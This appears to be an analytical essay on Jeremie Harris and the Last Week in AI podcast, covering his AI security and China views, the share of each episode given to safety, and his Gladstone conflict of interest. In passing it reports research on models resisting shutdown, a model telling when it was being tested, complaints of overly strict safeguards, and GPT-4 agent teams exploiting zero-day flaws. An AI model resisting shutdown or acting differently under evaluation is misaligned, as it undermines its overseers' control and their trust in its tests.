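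Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, helped develop a possible middle course, in which the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence. Edouard Harris praised the work for recognizing that the US might have to slow its rivals. But his intelligence contacts doubted that anyone could set security at a level that kept out criminals while leaving projects exposed to rival states.

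### What has happened since, and what would settle the dispute

Harris has consistently argued that limiting China's access to chips slows it down. In Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence* (2025), he and his brother argued that export controls would not be enough on their own. In 2026, Harris cited complaints about chip shortages from the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as proof that the controls worked. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* include evidence on both sides. The Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3 stopped accepting new paying customers because it was short of chips, but another Chinese company, Meituan, trained its LongCat model on domestic chips.

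The notes also mention AI talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent around the time of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit. In 2025 the brothers wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. The talks suggest that at least some officials now do, though the talks don't show that China would accept inspections.

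Inspections may depend on chips that report how they are used and reveal any tampering. Both brothers support research on such chips, and Edouard suggested spending a few billion dollars on it. But people they consulted doubted that the hardware could withstand tampering by a government with physical access and plenty of time. If engineers solved that problem, Harris would lose his main argument against a treaty if China agreed to install the chips, while a refusal would make Labenz's hopes for cooperation look much weaker.

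It would be easier to investigate theft than to find out whether an American project would make China race faster. Specialists using a state's methods could try to break into the labs and publish a summary of how far they got, and the government could declassify any proof that China has a frontier lab's weights. Judging the project's effect on China requires knowing what China is already doing, and Harris told Labenz that the US was terrible at monitoring that.

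## How Harris's concerns enter the weekly discussion

On *Last Week in AI*, Harris raises his concerns about AI a few minutes at a time, between stories about product launches and funding rounds. They influence which stories the show covers, how he explains technical papers and how much attention the show gives to chips. Kurenkov shares more of these concerns than his doubt that AI could exterminate humanity might suggest. The two disagree mostly about what a superintelligent system could do.

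### Stories about labs and lawmakers

Harris had just spent a week in Washington when he recorded Last Week in AI's *#170* (2024). The policy segment began with Aschenbrenner's essay predicting AGI by 2027. Harris said that Gladstone had investigated security at the frontier labs and found "deep and profound problems." He didn't think the labs could stop a foreign government from stealing their model weights, and he called the chances that someone had already taken important secrets "incredibly high."

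Harris was especially worried about ideas that make training cheaper, which he said researchers were discussing at parties and in coffee shops. He and his brother made much the same argument in their report ten months later.

Kurenkov read from the essay's introduction, which predicts an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party "if we're lucky" and a war if not. He called it "pretty dramatic" and very opinionated, but still recommended the essay because many people who work on AI safety think similarly. Harris thought it was one of the most sober assessments he had read. Neither examined Aschenbrenner's reasons for choosing 2027. Harris supported the date only by saying that it matched his understanding of what OpenAI expected internally, and he added that OpenAI could easily be wrong.

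The next story was an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees asked for protection when they warn the public about risks. Harris said the letter was consistent with what Gladstone had heard from dozens of whistleblowers and worried researchers, some of whom feared that their lab would retaliate against them. About three days before Gladstone published its State Department report, OpenAI had announced an internal hotline for such concerns. Harris inferred that the employees didn't trust the hotline, because they went to *The New York Times* instead. Kurenkov pointed out that two of the signatories came from Google DeepMind, and that everyone who still worked at OpenAI had signed anonymously.

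The hosts also followed legislation closely, particularly SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. They discussed it in at least five episodes from July to September 2024, according to the episode notes in Last Week in AI (2024) and Last Week in AI (2024). In episode 172 they covered a campaign against the bill by Y Combinator, which had backed Harris's first successful company. They spent almost ten minutes of episode 178 on an attack on the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and ten minutes of episode 180 on amendments that had weakened it.

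Such stories also appear when Harris is away. When Jon Krohn replaced him for episode 177, the show covered the smuggling of AI chips into China. When Gavin Purcell, another podcaster, was guest host, it covered a pledge by technology companies to build a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

### Papers about what models can do

Kurenkov usually introduces a safety paper and lets Harris explain the details. One paper in episode 170 tested whether teams of AI agents could exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. One agent planned the attack, another managed the team, and several specialists each tried a particular kind of hacking. The researchers used 15 real vulnerabilities but didn't describe them to the agents. Given five attempts, the team succeeded 53 percent of the time. In an earlier study, agents that did receive a description had succeeded 87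 percent of the time. Harris said the team already cost slightly less than a human hacker.

Both results came from GPT-4. Harris pointed out that OpenAI's testers had spent months looking for dangerous abilities in the model and hundreds of millions of people had then used it, yet everyone had missed this one. That is a good argument for caution, because it means a company can release a model without knowing what it can do.

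But Harris went further and said that the debate over whether language models could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack was "sort of over." The paper doesn't support this. Breaking into one program is much easier than shutting down a power grid, and some of the 15 flaws were only of medium severity. Kurenkov concluded more modestly that people don't have to believe in "AI doom" to care about alignment.

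The capabilities have since moved in the direction Harris expected. By September 2026, Last Week in AI was announcing OpenAI's first model with "critical" cyber abilities.

Harris can also accept a result that makes AI look less impressive. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, and Harris had often mentioned this to lawyers. New research discussed in episode 170 found that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. A fairer comparison put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile, and GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's work. Harris welcomed the correction and suggested that GPT-4 might be more like a "crappy lawyer." He mocked OpenAI for pointing out that its collaborators had run the test, while Kurenkov thought the mistake was understandable.

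By 2026 the hosts had much more research of this kind to discuss. Last Week in AI's *#239* (2026) covered papers on misaligned agents and on models that resist being shut down. In June they discussed Anthropic's safety findings for Fable 5, including signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it, as well as complaints that its safeguards were too strict (Last Week in AI, 2026).

### Chips and China

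Harris often brings up China in stories that seem to have little to do with national security. Episode 170 opened with Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kurenkov found its videos impressive but not as good as those OpenAI had shown. Harris explained that a fund controlled by China's internet regulator holds a "golden share" in Kuaishou, which lets the state outvote all other shareholders in certain circumstances. He added that the model might improve quickly with more computing power, if Kuaishou could get the processors.

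He also asked whether the US should build the servers for its largest training runs in the United Arab Emirates. This had become a practical question a year later, when Last Week in AI (2025) listed a five-minute item on OpenAI's plans for a huge data center in Abu Dhabi.

Much of the talk about chips happens outside the policy segment. In episode 208, recorded in May 2025, the hosts spent ten minutes of the business segment on Huawei's AI chips and on Chinese companies stockpiling Nvidia's. In the spring of 2026, they discussed leading Democrats' objections to a license for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to the timestamps in Last Week in AI.

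The show sometimes reads a lot into small pieces of news about China. In the notes to Last Week in AI's *#204*, the show interprets DeepSeek's restrictions on employee travel as a sign of a "wartime footing in AI competition." But a company might restrict travel simply to protect its trade secrets. Harris wants American labs to guard theirs much more carefully, and presents this as ordinary prudence.

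### What Kurenkov disputes

The hosts had one of their clearest disagreements in episode #232 of *Last Week in AI* (2026). A listener asked about "authoritarian lockdown," the danger that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Kurenkov passed the question to Harris, calling him "the safety hawk."

Harris began by observing that dictatorships have usually fallen because the population was stronger than the government. Good enough surveillance could change that, and he thought China might already be close. He saw the same danger in companies. If one lab builds an AI system that can improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the lab could end up with the power of a state. Harris said it made no difference that the leading labs are so evenly matched, which some people find reassuring, because one of them would still build such a system first.

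Kurenkov doubted that self-improvement could go that far, because of physical limits. He agreed that language models would make it much easier to monitor what people post and do, but said a dictatorship also needs soldiers and police. He argued that even a superintelligence would have limited power in the physical world until robots could do those jobs.

Harris replied that a government needs far fewer guns if it knows exactly who is plotting against it. It can also punish people without violence, for example by refusing to let someone travel or by withholding a relative's insulin.

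On physical limits, Harris mentioned Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature, and today's computers use vastly more. But Harris conceded that this didn't settle anything, because people who share his view have to show that better software alone could get dramatically more out of existing chips. He believed it could but offered no evidence, and the hosts left the question for another episode.

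Harris has the better argument about governments, because they already have police and mainly need to know whom to arrest. Kurenkov's objection is stronger against the idea of an all-powerful company. A lab has no army, so it would have to turn its software into physical power while governments could still stop it.

Later in the conversation, Kurenkov was more worried than Harris. He expected companies' willingness to provide AI for harmful purposes to be a bigger problem than alignment, and mentioned the labs' work for the Department of Defense. Harris wasn't sure that this work was harmful, given the competition with China.

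The subject returned in March, after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and OpenAI had accepted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of its models. Last Week in AI's *#236* (2026) spent about 25 minutes on the dispute and its consequences.

### Does safety fill half of each episode?

One listener complained in a review that it does. The timestamps in the episode notes show how long the policy and safety segment lasts. In episodes 131 and 132, both from 2023, it took up about 32 and 18 percent of the running time. The table adds twelve episodes from 2024 and one from 2026, all with complete timestamps and named hosts. For 2024 it counts the time up to the closing remarks, and for episode 236 it uses the length listed by Last Week in AI.

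| Episode | Kurenkov's co-host | Policy and safety (minutes) | Episode (minutes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | Daliana Liu | 4 | 102 | 4% |
| 168 | Gavin Purcell | 14 | 102 | 13% |
| 170 | Harris | 23 | 106 | 22% |
| 171 | Harris | 20 | 122 | 16% |
| 172 | Harris | 22 | 109 | 20% |
| 176 | Harris | 18 | 83 | 22% |
| 177 | Jon Krohn | 17 | 110 | 16% |
| 178 | Harris | 30 | 123 | 24% |
| 179 | Harris | 7 | 116 | 6% |
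| 180 | Harris | 20 | 122 | 17% |
| 181 | Harris | 24 | 134 | 18% |
| 182 | Harris | 18 | 94 | 19% |
| 236 | Harris | 29 | 89 | 32% |

On average in 2024, the segment took up 18 percent of an episode with Harris and 11 percent of one without him. Three episodes are too few to prove that he caused the difference, and an interview with Kurenkov filled a third of episode 167.

The notes for seven episodes from the spring of 2025 list the start time of each story but not when the episode ended. Policy came last in all seven. It probably filled less than half of each episode, because otherwise the final story would have had to run for at least 50 minutes, and the longest story in the 2024 sample ran for 16.

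This way of counting misses a lot of safety talk. The research segment of episode 170 included 18 minutes on two methods, one for seeing what happens inside a model and one for making models harder to misuse. The business segment had eight more minutes on AI investments and deals involving Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and China. Counting both brings the total to 46 percent. In episode 236, adding two business stories about the Pentagon dispute brings the total to half.

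Harris also raises his concerns in passing. Episode 232 discussed OpenAI's promise not to design ChatGPT to maximize the time people spend on it. Harris said that trying to maximize that time with so much computing power would be a "scary thing," and he had made the same point about Twitter years earlier. Kurenkov mostly talked about why OpenAI needed advertising, since only about 5 percent of its users pay.

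The policy segment also covers topics other than safety. In episode 178, it included a court ruling that Google had monopolized search.

The complaint was therefore an exaggeration for 2024, unless the listener counted every mention of alignment, security and China. It fits some of 2026 much better. In the August episode on the hacking incidents, policy took up 74 minutes, more than 60 percent of the running time. But a weekly news show would have had to cover those incidents whoever was hosting.

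### Listeners and Harris's commercial interest

At the start of episode 170, Kurenkov read out a three-star review titled "Less AI doom please." He replied that the show didn't discuss doom very much, and that alignment and safety should matter even to people who aren't worried about extinction. Harris said critical feedback was always the best kind, then took it back and asked everyone to say nice things. Kurenkov also mentioned an email from a listener who was glad to have Harris back as "a lively co-host."

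Other reviews are similarly divided between listeners who praise the show's balance and depth and those who find it alarmist. The reviews are weak evidence of what the audience as a whole thinks, because they are undated and people with strong opinions are more likely to write one.

One reviewer makes the more serious charge that Harris has a commercial interest in what he says. He does, because Gladstone, which GZERO described in 2024 as a four-person firm, gets more work when governments are worried about AI.

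Harris is open about his connection to Gladstone. At the start of episode 170, he named it and called it a national security company. By episode 232, his introduction was only "Gladstone AI, AI, national security, all that stuff." A regular listener would know what he meant, but a new one wouldn't learn from either introduction that governments pay the company for advice on the dangers he discusses.

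The show has given Harris's reports little time. Episode 160 (2024) spent five and a half minutes on the State Department report, compared with six on Nvidia's new chip. The episode's title included "Jeremie's Action Plan", which made his involvement clear. In episode 208, the hosts spent four minutes on a report about Chinese espionage in data centers, almost certainly the one Harris had just published with his brother. The notes for that episode give only the news headline and omit his name, so the disclosure was weaker.

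Harris was already making podcast episodes about AI safety while he worked at SharpestMinds, before he had a company that could profit from the subject. This suggests that he didn't adopt his views for money. Still, even a sincere view may be harder to change once a person's income depends on it.

A bigger problem for listeners is how often Harris relies on private information. In episode 170 he supported his claims about the labs with Gladstone's investigation and with whistleblowers from "labs that shall not be named." He has good reasons to protect these people, but listeners have to trust him. Each mention of the investigation also advertises Gladstone.

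Bias would show up as a pattern, such as mistakes that always exaggerate the danger or a habit of ignoring reassuring results. Harris's mistaken claim about catastrophic cyberattacks does exaggerate the danger. The bar exam story is a counterexample. So is the last item in episode 236, about an error that had led the research group METR to overestimate the length of tasks recent AI models could complete by 10 to 20 percent.

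A fair test would start with a list of each week's most important AI stories, made by someone who didn't know which ones the show chose. If the hosts regularly skipped the reassuring stories, and did so less often when Harris was away, that would support the reviewer's criticism.
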